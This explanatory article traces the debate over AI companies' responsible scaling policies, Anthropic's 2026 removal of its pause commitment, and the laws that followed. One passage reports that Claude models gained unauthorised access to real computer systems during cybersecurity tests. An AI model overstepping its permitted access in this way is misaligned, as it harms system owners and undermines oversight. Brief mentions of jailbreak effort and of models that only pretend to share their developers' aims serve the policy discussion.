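# The debate over whether responsible scaling policies help or hinder stronger AI safety demands

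## What responsible scaling policies are and how the dispute began

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a document in which an AI company ties the further development or release of its models to safeguards that match the models' dangerous capabilities. "Scaling" here means making models more capable, whether through more computing power or better methods. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis from the research institute GovAI. These include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

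Responsible scaling policies (RSPs) began as voluntary promises. The idea came from people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, as did much of the sharpest criticism. Supporters expected the policies to prepare the way for enforceable pauses and strict law. Critics feared they would crowd out demands that go beyond company policies: an immediate pause, limits on the computing power used for training, licensing, or a law that lets a government stop a model. Both camps can now draw on three years of events, including Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to remove its promise to pause.

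### An if-then commitment, worked through

RSPs consist largely of if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the idea, gives the general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay development or release if it needs time to get them there. The level of capability that triggers the safeguards is called the capability threshold. Karnofsky saw the commitments as a compromise between people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive. Someone who thinks they are decades away can accept a commitment that will require little beyond testing for years, while someone who expects them next year gets real precautions soon.

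The standard example is help with biological and chemical weapons. Someone with enough expertise in biology could probably build a dangerous pathogen already, and the worry is that a chatbot could give that expertise to people who lack it. Anthropic (2023) built much of its first policy around this risk. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A chess program was at ASL-1. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that might produce some weapons information a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be useful in practice. A model reached ASL-3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of deliberate catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, above what search engines and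 textbooks already allowed. A model could also reach ASL-3 by passing half of a set of tests for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

The threshold depends on a model's abilities, so a model that refuses to discuss anthrax can still cross it. Anthropic counted any ability that further training could bring out for less than 1% of the original training cost, because someone who stole the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) could remove its refusals for about that much.

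Crossing the threshold calls for two sets of safeguards, one before training and one before use. Anthropic promised that before training an ASL-3 model, it would have security good enough that terrorists, criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights, and states could not do so without significant expense. Before using such a model, even internally, it would put protections against misuse in place. The model would have to withstand world-class experts spending at least dozens of hours on each subject trying to extract dangerous help. Classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, would look for attempts at catastrophic misuse. The company would also patch newly discovered jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions, within a fraction of the time an attacker would need to do catastrophic harm.

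All of this depends on noticing in time that a model is nearing the threshold. Anthropic committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as more hardware, and at least every three months. It aimed to have the tests trigger with a sixfold margin before the level of real concern, so that a model that narrowly missed the trigger could grow fourfold before the next test and still be below that level. If a test was triggered before the security measures were ready, the company would stop training while staff checked whether the alarm was false. If it was, they would write better tests, amend the policy and resume training. Otherwise, training would stay stopped until the measures were in place. If a model had already passed the level of concern, the company would lock down its weights and consider deleting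 them.

The tests are the weak point of the design. As Karnofsky explains in the Carnegie piece, the ideal experiment would give novices a model and basic equipment, ask them to make a weapon, and compare them with a group that has no model, but nobody can run it. Evaluators mostly used question-and-answer tests that are strictly easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Anthropic (2026) recounts acting on this kind of doubt in May 2025, when it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low but could not show that it was high.

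### The promise to pause, and the ways out of it

The general definition comes from ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and has been called METR since December 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) says that an RSP sets out how much capability a developer is "prepared to handle safely with their current protective measures", and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling until those measures improve. According to METR, a good policy also includes procedures for catching warning signs, a readiness to stop, and a way for outsiders to check that the company is keeping its word.

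Anthropic wrote that following the ASL scheme implied a commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its "scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures for the relevant level. It also undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford such a pause. The pause is conditional, beginning when a stated danger sign appears and ending when stated safeguards are met. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its answer to questions from the British government that autumn, Anthropic called the commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

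Both documents also contained an escape clause, which lets a company proceed without the promised safeguards if less careful rivals are about to overtake it. METR offered its version as an option for any developer. A company could keep scaling if it believed that the risk from other companies' scaling was unacceptably high and had exhausted other means of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

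Anthropic's 2023 version was narrower. It applied to an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, in which AI would itself help in the defence. Anthropic could then imagine loosening its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and it would make its reasons public as far as possible. Neither version required the company to get anyone's permission. Anthropic widened its clause in the second version of the policy. According to Williams and Freund, it could then lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures.

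Anthropic could also get out of a commitment more simply, by amending the policy. Its board could do this after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees that the company had set up to choose some of its directors. The company had to publish changes before they took effect, and it expected most of them to be incremental.

### The autumn of 2023

The call for a pause came before the policies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

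Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September, and ARC Evals published its introduction to RSPs a week later. The two documents had shared origins. ARC Evals, then part of the Alignment Research Center founded by the researcher Paul Christiano, credited him with much of the content and design of RSPs and Karnofsky with help on the framing. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice, and Christiano was one of the first members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

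Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) made the dispute public on 14 October. Evan Hubinger disclosed at the top of the post that he was a research scientist at Anthropic and had helped to draft its policy. He had earlier spent three years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its pessimism about AI. Hubinger welcomed the pressure from pause campaigners but thought they had no coherent policy to offer. He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and should press for companies to write that condition into their RSPs and for governments then to make it law.

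Christiano's *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), published the same month, supports the policies but denies that they can replace regulation. Christiano also grants that a lasting, well-enforced global pause that included computer hardware would reduce the risk further. However, he doubts that such a pause is politically achievable, and he does not want it to be the only option.

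On 25 October, Siméon Campos of the French nonprofit SaferAI responded to the enthusiasm with *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023). Campos had spent about ten months writing AI standards in European and international bodies, alongside risk managers from fields such as medical devices and cars. He thought RSPs left out basic steps that those industries take for granted, and he recommended the alternative he worked on himself. He called the escape clause a "white knight clause" because every company sees itself as the good one, but he was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened form of it.

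The next day ARC Evals revised its introduction. *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, a forum copy of the September text, described RSPs as "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of major catastrophes. The new text compared them only with business as usual, and added that voluntary commitments would not be enough and that the group did not intend them to replace regulation. A footnote explained that the group made the change because readers had worried that ARC Evals would seem to prefer conditional pauses to an immediate one, even if the world could reliably achieve an immediate global pause.

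Karnofsky (2023) backed RSPs in *We're Not Ready*, published on 27 October. He wrote that if it were up to him the world would pause now, but he thought far more people would agree to a pause under stated conditions than to an unconditional one. Karnofsky worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. A commenter, Greg Colbourn, read the first half of the post as nearly his own view and asked how much the family tie explained the second half. Karnofsky moved to the Carnegie Endowment in April 2024, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and led the rewrite of its policy that removed the pause commitment.

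Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of this exchange, had no such tie, and he distrusted the terminology. In *What's up with “Responsible Scaling Policies”?* (2023), a written dialogue with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, he objected that developers can only use a policy to state what they believe they can handle safely, which may differ from what they can actually handle. He proposed the name "Conditional Pause Commitments" instead, and Greenblatt agreed that it was better. Habryka also wanted to object early because he thought most people in AI safety already worked for the companies, and he expected outsiders' objections to carry little weight in a few years.

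Before hosting the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, the British government asked the leading companies what they were doing about "responsible capability scaling". At the summit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented his company's voluntary policy, published six weeks earlier, to the assembled governments as a prototype for regulation.

### Three questions in one dispute

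People who argue over whether RSPs help or hinder are often answering different questions. One is whether an RSP will make a company stop when a model crosses a threshold and the safeguards are not ready. That depends on the policy's wording, its escape clause, the power to amend it and the pressure from competitors. It also depends on what sort of document an RSP is. Habryka distinguished a forecast of what a company expects to do from a contract that holds it to doing so, and he suspected that a company that feared being held to its words would promise little. Karnofsky, looking back in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of the project. He had wanted the policies to push companies to build safeguards faster, to try out practices that regulators could later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks.

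Another question is how the policies affect legislation. Legislators may treat company practice as a minimum and require more, or they may copy it and stop there. A company's sincerity does not settle this, because a government can enact a rule that the company that devised it has abandoned, or decline to regulate an industry that keeps its promises.

The policies may also mislead policymakers about the danger itself. An official who reads that a company has numbered safety levels and a plan for "responsible scaling" may conclude that experts know where the danger begins and how to contain it. That conclusion could be false even if the company kept every promise and good laws followed. Christiano, who favoured RSPs, had doubts about the name for this reason.

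People in this debate can easily talk past one another, as Hubinger and Campos did. In a comment on Campos's post, Hubinger called the post frustrating because nearly all of it argued that existing RSPs were insufficient, which he already believed. He thought they disagreed only about one short paragraph on policy. Campos believed that dangerous systems would arrive before governments had time to correct a weak first law. Hubinger expected AI's growing economic importance to keep bringing lawmakers back to the issue, so a weak law now would make a better one easier to pass later.

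## Whether a conditional pause can replace a demand to pause

Hubinger bases his case for RSPs in *RSPs are pauses done right* on the difference between a pause, which ends, and a stop, which does not. He argues that campaigners who had a condition for resuming could put it into an RSP, which a company or government can enact, whereas "pause" alone gives a company or government nothing definite to do. He also claimed that nobody liked the six-month pause proposal or was campaigning for it.

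An immediate pause halts training until someone shows that it is safe to continue, while an RSP lets training continue until a test shows that a model is near a dangerous level. Hubinger's substitute therefore works only if the tests give warning in time and the company then stops.

### From capability tests to a hard gate

Hubinger trusted the tests because he distinguished capability evaluations from safety evaluations. A capability evaluation measures whether a model could do something, such as copy itself to other computers, if it were trying, while a safety evaluation measures whether it would ever try. He thought developers could do capability evaluations reliably with careful engineering and fine-tuning (extra training that brings out what a model is able to do), but nobody yet knew how to do reliable safety evaluations.

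His plan puts off the need for them. Companies first promise to stop scaling at set levels of capability and to resume only when they meet set targets for safety, alignment and security. While models are weak, the plan relies almost entirely on capability evaluations, since a model that could not take control from people does not have to be proved trustworthy. For models that might be able to take control, every company leaves the safety requirement blank and says openly that it does not know what to require. Governments then turn the voluntary system into law.

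Hubinger hoped that by the time such a model was close, researchers would be able to fill in the blank with "understanding-based" evaluations. These would examine the inside of a model closely enough to rule out, for example, that it was only pretending to share its developers' aims. Governments would require developers to pass them before scaling further. A developer that could not pass would have to stop scaling and move its people to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, until they had solved the problem. Hubinger offered this as one way things could go well and did not say that he expected it.

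He sympathised with people who wanted an outright stop but thought it was not yet realistic. He argued that a stop asks companies and governments to give up value they already have, while a threshold set above today's models costs them only profits they might make later, which they give up more easily. A stop is also not tied to any particular demonstrated danger and allows no partial wins along the way. He thought even someone who wanted a full stop would do best to campaign for RSPs with thresholds that were essentially impossible to meet.

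### Objections to a promise a company makes to itself

Hubinger complained that pause campaigners had not said when their pause would end, but he could not say when his own would end for the most dangerous models. This gap is a problem for his argument as well as for the engineers. If researchers never worked out what should allow development to resume, his conditional pause would become a stop of unknown length, and companies would face the sacrifice he had called unrealistic. They would also have a strong motive to adopt a condition that was easier to meet.

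A company can also rewrite its own promise. Habryka raised this issue in 2023 when he asked whether an RSP was a forecast or a contract. In response to a related complaint that Anthropic's policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Hubinger said the conditions were in the text. He was right about the text of the 2023 policy, which specified which tests would trigger a halt and which security measures would end it. But someone deciding whether to stop campaigning for a pause needs to know whether that text will still be in force when a test result calls for a halt.

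Campos's "white knight clause" objection matters most in a close race. If every policy contains an escape clause and every company thinks itself the careful one, the promises fail together when a pause is most needed. Anthropic adopted a wider clause after 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) allowed the company to lower its safeguards once a less careful rival posed a serious risk to the world, on the grounds that its own addition to the risk would then be small. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including the part from its own systems, and press the US government to act. The clause was open to Campos's objection because any other company in the race could reason the same way.

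In early 2025, a reviewer of Hubinger's post on LessWrong judged that RSPs enforced through regulation might be "pauses done right", but that voluntary ones were not, because companies seemed unlikely to pause alone for as long as it took to reach a reasonable level of safety. The reviewer pointed out that even Anthropic had not written the requirements for ASL-4 about a year and a half after its first policy.

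### Anthropic removes the commitment

Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026, dropping its commitment to pause on its own. In the introduction to the current revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company explains the change by arguing that the risk to the world depends on all developers, and that if one pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It removed the commitment before it had ever been required to pause, and had never had to use the escape clause.

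Two duties to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. They apply to a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may drop this requirement once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. Neither duty covers a close race in which some competitor is careless. The stricter safeguards that the old policy would have required of Anthropic alone are now mostly recommendations to the whole industry.

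Karnofsky's defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* starts with the original design, which assumed that a company would see that its models had become dangerous, early enough to prevent harm and clearly enough to persuade others. But more than nine months after Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, and after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk from biological weapons was high. Karnofsky expects companies to spend a long time unable to show that a model is safe or to convince anyone that it is dangerous. In the current political climate, he thinks, a company that paused in that position would look "deluded and over-alarmist" while its rivals found it easier to raise money and hire.

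Karnofsky also saw no plausible way for Anthropic to have the next set of safeguards ready in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting its models so severely that it came to much the same. People generally took ASL-4 and ASL-5 to mean protecting model weights against state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the corresponding capabilities within two years. The prospect of pausing or restricting its models was already affecting how the company judged them. He described enormous pressure to find that they lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track, although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

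Karnofsky did not see the removal of the pause commitment as a defeat, because a substantial voluntary pause had never been one of his core goals for RSPs. He credited the policy with making Claude much harder to jailbreak on weapons topics than it would otherwise have been, mainly because a public goal backed by the leadership got many busy teams to cooperate. Habryka was less impressed, and guessed that about ten hours of effort would still break any model. His example turned out to involve a chemical weapon, which the safeguards did not cover at the time. A commenter who had worked on the attack said that a later method, which did work for biology, took closer to 40 hours and that the vulnerability had since been patched.

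Karnofsky's most damaging point against Hubinger's original argument is his doubt that the conditions for a pause can be adequately written down in advance. Hubinger had told pause campaigners to write their condition into a policy. Two and a half years later, Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the best-known policy, had very little confidence that anyone could specify such conditions well enough to make a binding commitment, because so much depends on the politics of the moment and on what evidence will persuade people. He could still imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, and had a private document describing some of them.

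### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Karnofsky noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that revising it was hard. He had begun pushing for the change in February 2025, and it took him a year. He conceded that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding [itself] to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression.

In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. In almost every conversation about it, they said he should hold Anthropic to its thresholds. Some told him that the company was aiming for security against state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it could not achieve this. He had replied, in public and in private, that the target was unachievable and that people should assume Anthropic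 would change it before having to meet it. Employees told him that he lacked the expertise to judge. He considers the policy change a meaningful breach of a promise, but he exempts Karnofsky, whom he had found consistent throughout.

This account is mostly one man's recollection of private conversations. But Karnofsky's concession makes it more believable, and Habryka's forecast about the security target was right.

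Habryka cited a public exchange in which Hubinger claimed that the pause conditions were clear. Hubinger replied that he had been answering someone who said the policy did not state when Anthropic would pause, but that it did. He said that whether Anthropic might later change the policy was a separate question. Habryka compared this to a website that assures a worried user that it has committed never to share private messages, then amends its privacy policy and shares them. I think the comparison is hard to rebut for anyone who was asked what Anthropic would actually do.

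Hubinger now accepts that the original theory deserves less weight. He wrote in the same thread that it had always depended heavily on RSPs turning into regulation, which had become extremely unlikely, and that version 3.0 relied on transparency instead. Habryka thinks the choice to pursue conditional commitments shaped where people in AI safety went to work more than any other choice, and that they should now campaign for rules that bind immediately, such as limits on the computing power used for training. A dozen companies published if-then policies, so his claim that no company had signed up to such commitments goes too far, though the company that went furthest did withdraw its promise to pause.

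One of Hubinger's own arguments helps explain why. He had recommended conditional commitments partly because companies give up future value more readily than present value. But as a threshold approaches, the future value becomes present value, and the promise becomes harder to keep. By early 2026, Anthropic's leaders thought the next thresholds might be less than two years away.

### What slowed Anthropic afterwards

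Anthropic did halt some work later in 2026. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models were running without their usual safeguards for the tests, and a misconfigured outside test environment had let them reach the internet. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, reported on 1 September that the company had then paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. These are simulated settings in which a model learns by trial and error. Anthropic wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around the models. Most of the training had resumed by the time of the report, but some high-risk environments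 were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring.

This halt looks much like a conditional pause, since it began with a danger sign, in this case an actual incident, and ended with safeguards. However, version 3.4 did not oblige Anthropic to stop training after an incident. For misaligned models in high-stakes settings, the company planned to describe the models' capabilities, behaviour and monitoring in its risk reports. The most relevant wording is that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" even where its commitments about competitors did not apply. Anthropic had added a clarification in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Version 2.2 tied its training pause to capabilities, so the old promise would not clearly have required this halt either.

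The threshold for automated AI research is a better test because both versions of the policy had one. Under version 3.4, Anthropic crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects two years' worth of AI progress in one year and automation is plausibly a major reason. For example, if computing power and algorithms would normally each improve threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain overall, doubling the pace would produce a gain of about 81-fold.

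On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article comparing the filing with the policy, notes that the company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes it as plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the risk report, but that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold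 in July.

Crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to pause. Its plans at that level include ambitious security research, logging all critical AI development and having AI check the logs, systematic alignment assessments, and outside review of its risk reports. Anthropic could be required to delay only under the provisions about competitors, and only if it had clear evidence that no rival would soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that every rival with one had contained the risk. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote later that month that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes a clear lead hard to establish. The filing said only that the company was evaluating the implications.

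Version 2.2 would have required much more. Its nearest equivalent threshold was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". At that level Anthropic required at least ASL-4 security, which would protect the weights from theft by state-level attackers, and it expected to require a written case that it had dealt with the risks from misaligned models. Mythos 5.2 could probably have stayed in use, since Anthropic did not think it had reached the threshold. A successor that did reach it would have had to wait until the security was in place. The detailed instructions for pausing training covered only ASL-3, and Anthropic had never fully specified ASL-4. Karnofsky nevertheless understood the old policy to require a pause or slowdown at this point. The company could still have invoked its escape clause or amended the policy.

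The episode also gives some support to Karnofsky's view that companies assess themselves more honestly when the result does not force them to stop. Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold based on a forecast, which it would have had strong reason to avoid doing when such an announcement meant a pause. But a company selling shares has other reasons to disclose risks, so the change in policy may not explain the announcement.

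Twenty days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company had decided to require better alignment and security for those models than it then had. No incident had prompted the delay. The six weeks refer to pretraining, although several headlines described a pause in releases, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

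Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, and that its shares rose about 7% when the market opened. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, calling for a ban on using AI to build ever more capable successors, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with it in recent months. Nolan does not establish that this pressure caused the delay, and Amodei presented the delay as the company's own initiative.

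Version 3.4 did not require the delay, unless Anthropic privately judged that one of the provisions about competitors applied. Amodei did not want the delay taken as a step towards a general halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay announcing it, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The new delay has a purpose and a provisional end date, but Anthropic chose the standard shortly before applying it and will itself decide whether it has met that standard. Under version 2.2, the next model, if expected to cross the research threshold, would have had to wait for protection against state-level theft, which Karnofsky thought might take years.

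## Whether company policies raise or limit what the law requires

A company that sets its own safety standard can also lower it, as Anthropic did when it removed its promise to pause. A law could stop companies from doing this. Supporters of RSPs said from the start that they wanted such a law, and the debate is over whether the policies have made one more likely.

### How a company policy could lead to a law

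At Bletchley, Amodei called RSPs a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. He did not want governments to copy Anthropic's policy into law, because it was a first attempt and almost certainly flawed. He hoped companies would refine such policies by using them, and governments would take the best parts of each and build testing and auditing regimes with proper oversight.

Hubinger gave two reasons to expect governments to follow. He argued that early wins build influence, so campaigners who secure a modest measure are better placed to ask for the next one. He also thought governments were good at making the last holdouts comply. Once most leading companies have accepted a rule, a law has to force only the rest, and the companies that already follow it have a reason to want their competitors bound too.

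Christiano was more guarded. He thought it unlikely that every company would adopt a voluntary policy or that anyone would oversee the policies adequately, and he wrote that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. He supported RSPs because they would give regulators information about existing practice, make serious precautions seem legitimate, and develop procedures that a law would need. He would have had "significant reservations" if he had thought they made regulation harder, but he had mostly seen people propose RSPs where the likely alternative was less action. His support therefore depends on a political judgement, and a policy that is better than nothing could still do harm if it displaced a strict law.

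### How a company policy could get in the way

Lawmakers may settle for what companies already do, which is why Campos feared that a weak version would become the law. Research on environmental rules gives the worry some support. For *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz ran experiments with three groups that press for environmental regulation: voters, activists and government officials. When companies restrained themselves through fairly modest voluntary programmes, all three groups became less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

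AI companies nearly meet that last condition, since most leading developers now have a policy. But the experiments measured people's attitudes, so they cannot show whether a legislature would have passed a stricter AI law without these policies. They also did not test the process Amodei was counting on, in which regulators watch a voluntary scheme for several years and then build on it.

Company policies could also weaken the law by diverting money, staff and political attention from campaigns for stricter rules, even if no lawmaker considered the policies sufficient. In a February 2026 exchange with Karnofsky, Habryka argued that about three years earlier, people in AI safety could have told policymakers that progress was already too fast and asked for direct limits, chiefly on the computing power used for training. Instead, he wrote, most of the field's resources went to testing groups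 such as METR and Apollo, which would determine when a policy's conditions had been met, and to work within companies and governments on how to respond. He guessed that about 60% of talent and funding had moved to plans of this kind.

Others disputed the figure. One commenter thought it overlooked a lot of technical work on misalignment. Another, who was involved in METR's hiring, said only two or three of its current employees had come from full-time technical jobs in AI safety. A third recognised about half the names on METR's staff list as people who had been in the field for years and would probably be working on something related. None of this shows what those people would have achieved by campaigning for limits on training.

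Habryka and Karnofsky also disagreed about what politicians would accept. Habryka thought there had been much less support for conditional rules than for direct ones. Karnofsky had seen almost no support for limiting the size of training runs, and the computing thresholds he had come across in legislation only triggered reporting duties. He agreed that some of the founding hopes for RSPs now looked untenable, but thought the same evidence counted even more heavily against movements for an immediate pause. Habryka replied that political support for slowing AI was roughly what he had expected in 2023, perhaps slightly higher, and that he had never expected much.

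The laws passed so far support Karnofsky on the narrow point, because none of the main ones caps training. But a cap would also be unlikely if Habryka were right and few influential people had asked for one.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California offers the closest thing to a test, because its legislature passed a stricter bill before a weaker one. The stricter bill, SB 1047, passed in August 2024 and covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan and be able to shut a model down. It would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as helping someone build a weapon capable of mass casualties.

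Anthropic had written to legislators that July offering its support if they amended the bill. Under its proposed changes, the state could act before any harm occurred only if a company had failed to produce or carry out a safety plan, had made false statements about it, or was creating an imminent danger. Each company would decide what went into its own plan. If a catastrophe happened, a court could consider the plan's quality in judging whether the company had taken reasonable care. Anthropic also asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models, the most advanced AI models.

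Legislators made several of these changes. In August, Amodei wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost, not on the risks of how people used them.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei attributes his mixed feelings about SB 1047 partly to experience with the RSP. He writes that when a company sets itself a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, the ones that turn out to matter very little are likely to take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A company can rewrite its policy much more easily than a legislature can rewrite a law. Amodei had presented the RSP as a prototype for regulation, and running it gave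 him a reason to want less detailed regulation.

He concluded at the time that the law should require transparency first. Exactly a year after his veto, Newsom signed such a law, California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, usually called SB 53. It requires large developers to write, implement and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to report serious safety incidents. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that provisions of both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more.

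Under California's SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable. But the company writes the framework and may change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code also lets the company redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 gives the state no power to stop a training run or block a release. The Legislature wrote in the act's findings that it meant to create more transparency, and that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care".

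SB 53 was in force when Anthropic removed its pause commitment in February 2026, but it did not prevent the change. Anthropic meets its legal duties through public documents, including a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. The law is close to what Anthropic asked for in 2024, which was a requirement that companies have a plan but choose its contents themselves.

New York took a similar course. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In December Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. Under the amended act, developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

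In both states, legislators voted to ban dangerous releases, but the law the governor signed required companies to publish a plan and follow it. Company policies did not stop legislators from seeking stricter rules, though they may have made it easier for the governors to accept weaker ones, because the large developers already had published frameworks. However, Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 did not concern voluntary policies, and the companies that lobbied against strict rules would have done so without such policies.

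### The European Code of Practice

The European Union went further with its AI Act, which requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model. A Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet these duties. Under Measure 4.2 of the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), a company that signs may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If it finds them unacceptable, it must put suitable safeguards in place, according to the *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) by ALLAI, a Dutch AI policy group.

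Measure 4.2 of the Code is an if-then commitment that covers development as well as release. When Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that no one had come close to regulation requiring companies to pause under certain circumstances, a commenter asked whether Measure 4.2 did exactly that. It does on paper, but the company defines the level of risk it will accept, within the Code's rules for setting one, and first judges whether a model exceeds it. A company can also decline to sign the Code and show in another way that it complies with the AI Act.

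Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and can fine a company that does not comply. It is the only law discussed here that lets a government force a halt when it disagrees with a developer's own assessment. Such an order would keep the model off the European market but would not stop a company in California from training its next one.

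CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the Code's safety chapter sets a minimum standard "far beyond current industry practices". This suggests that lawmakers won't always just copy what companies do. The Code also calls for at least state-of-the-art methods in many cases, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. So if one company develops a better test or safeguard, the others may have to catch up, which is close to what Amodei described at Bletchley. Even Campos, who had called RSPs "risk management done wrong", described the Code in a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, as "a very comprehensive risk management text".

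In Europe, however, a statute made managing systemic risk compulsory before the Code existed, and the companies' policies then helped to show what that could involve. California and New York took most of the substance of their laws from the same kind of policy.

### What passes easily from practice into law

In a February 2026 review, Anthropic counted all three measures among the successes of its policy. It wrote that the principles behind its framework and other companies' frameworks had helped inform early laws. Anthropic had also hoped to persuade other companies and governments to act whenever a model crossed a threshold, but its ambiguous test results were weak evidence that they should. It wrote that safety had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level.

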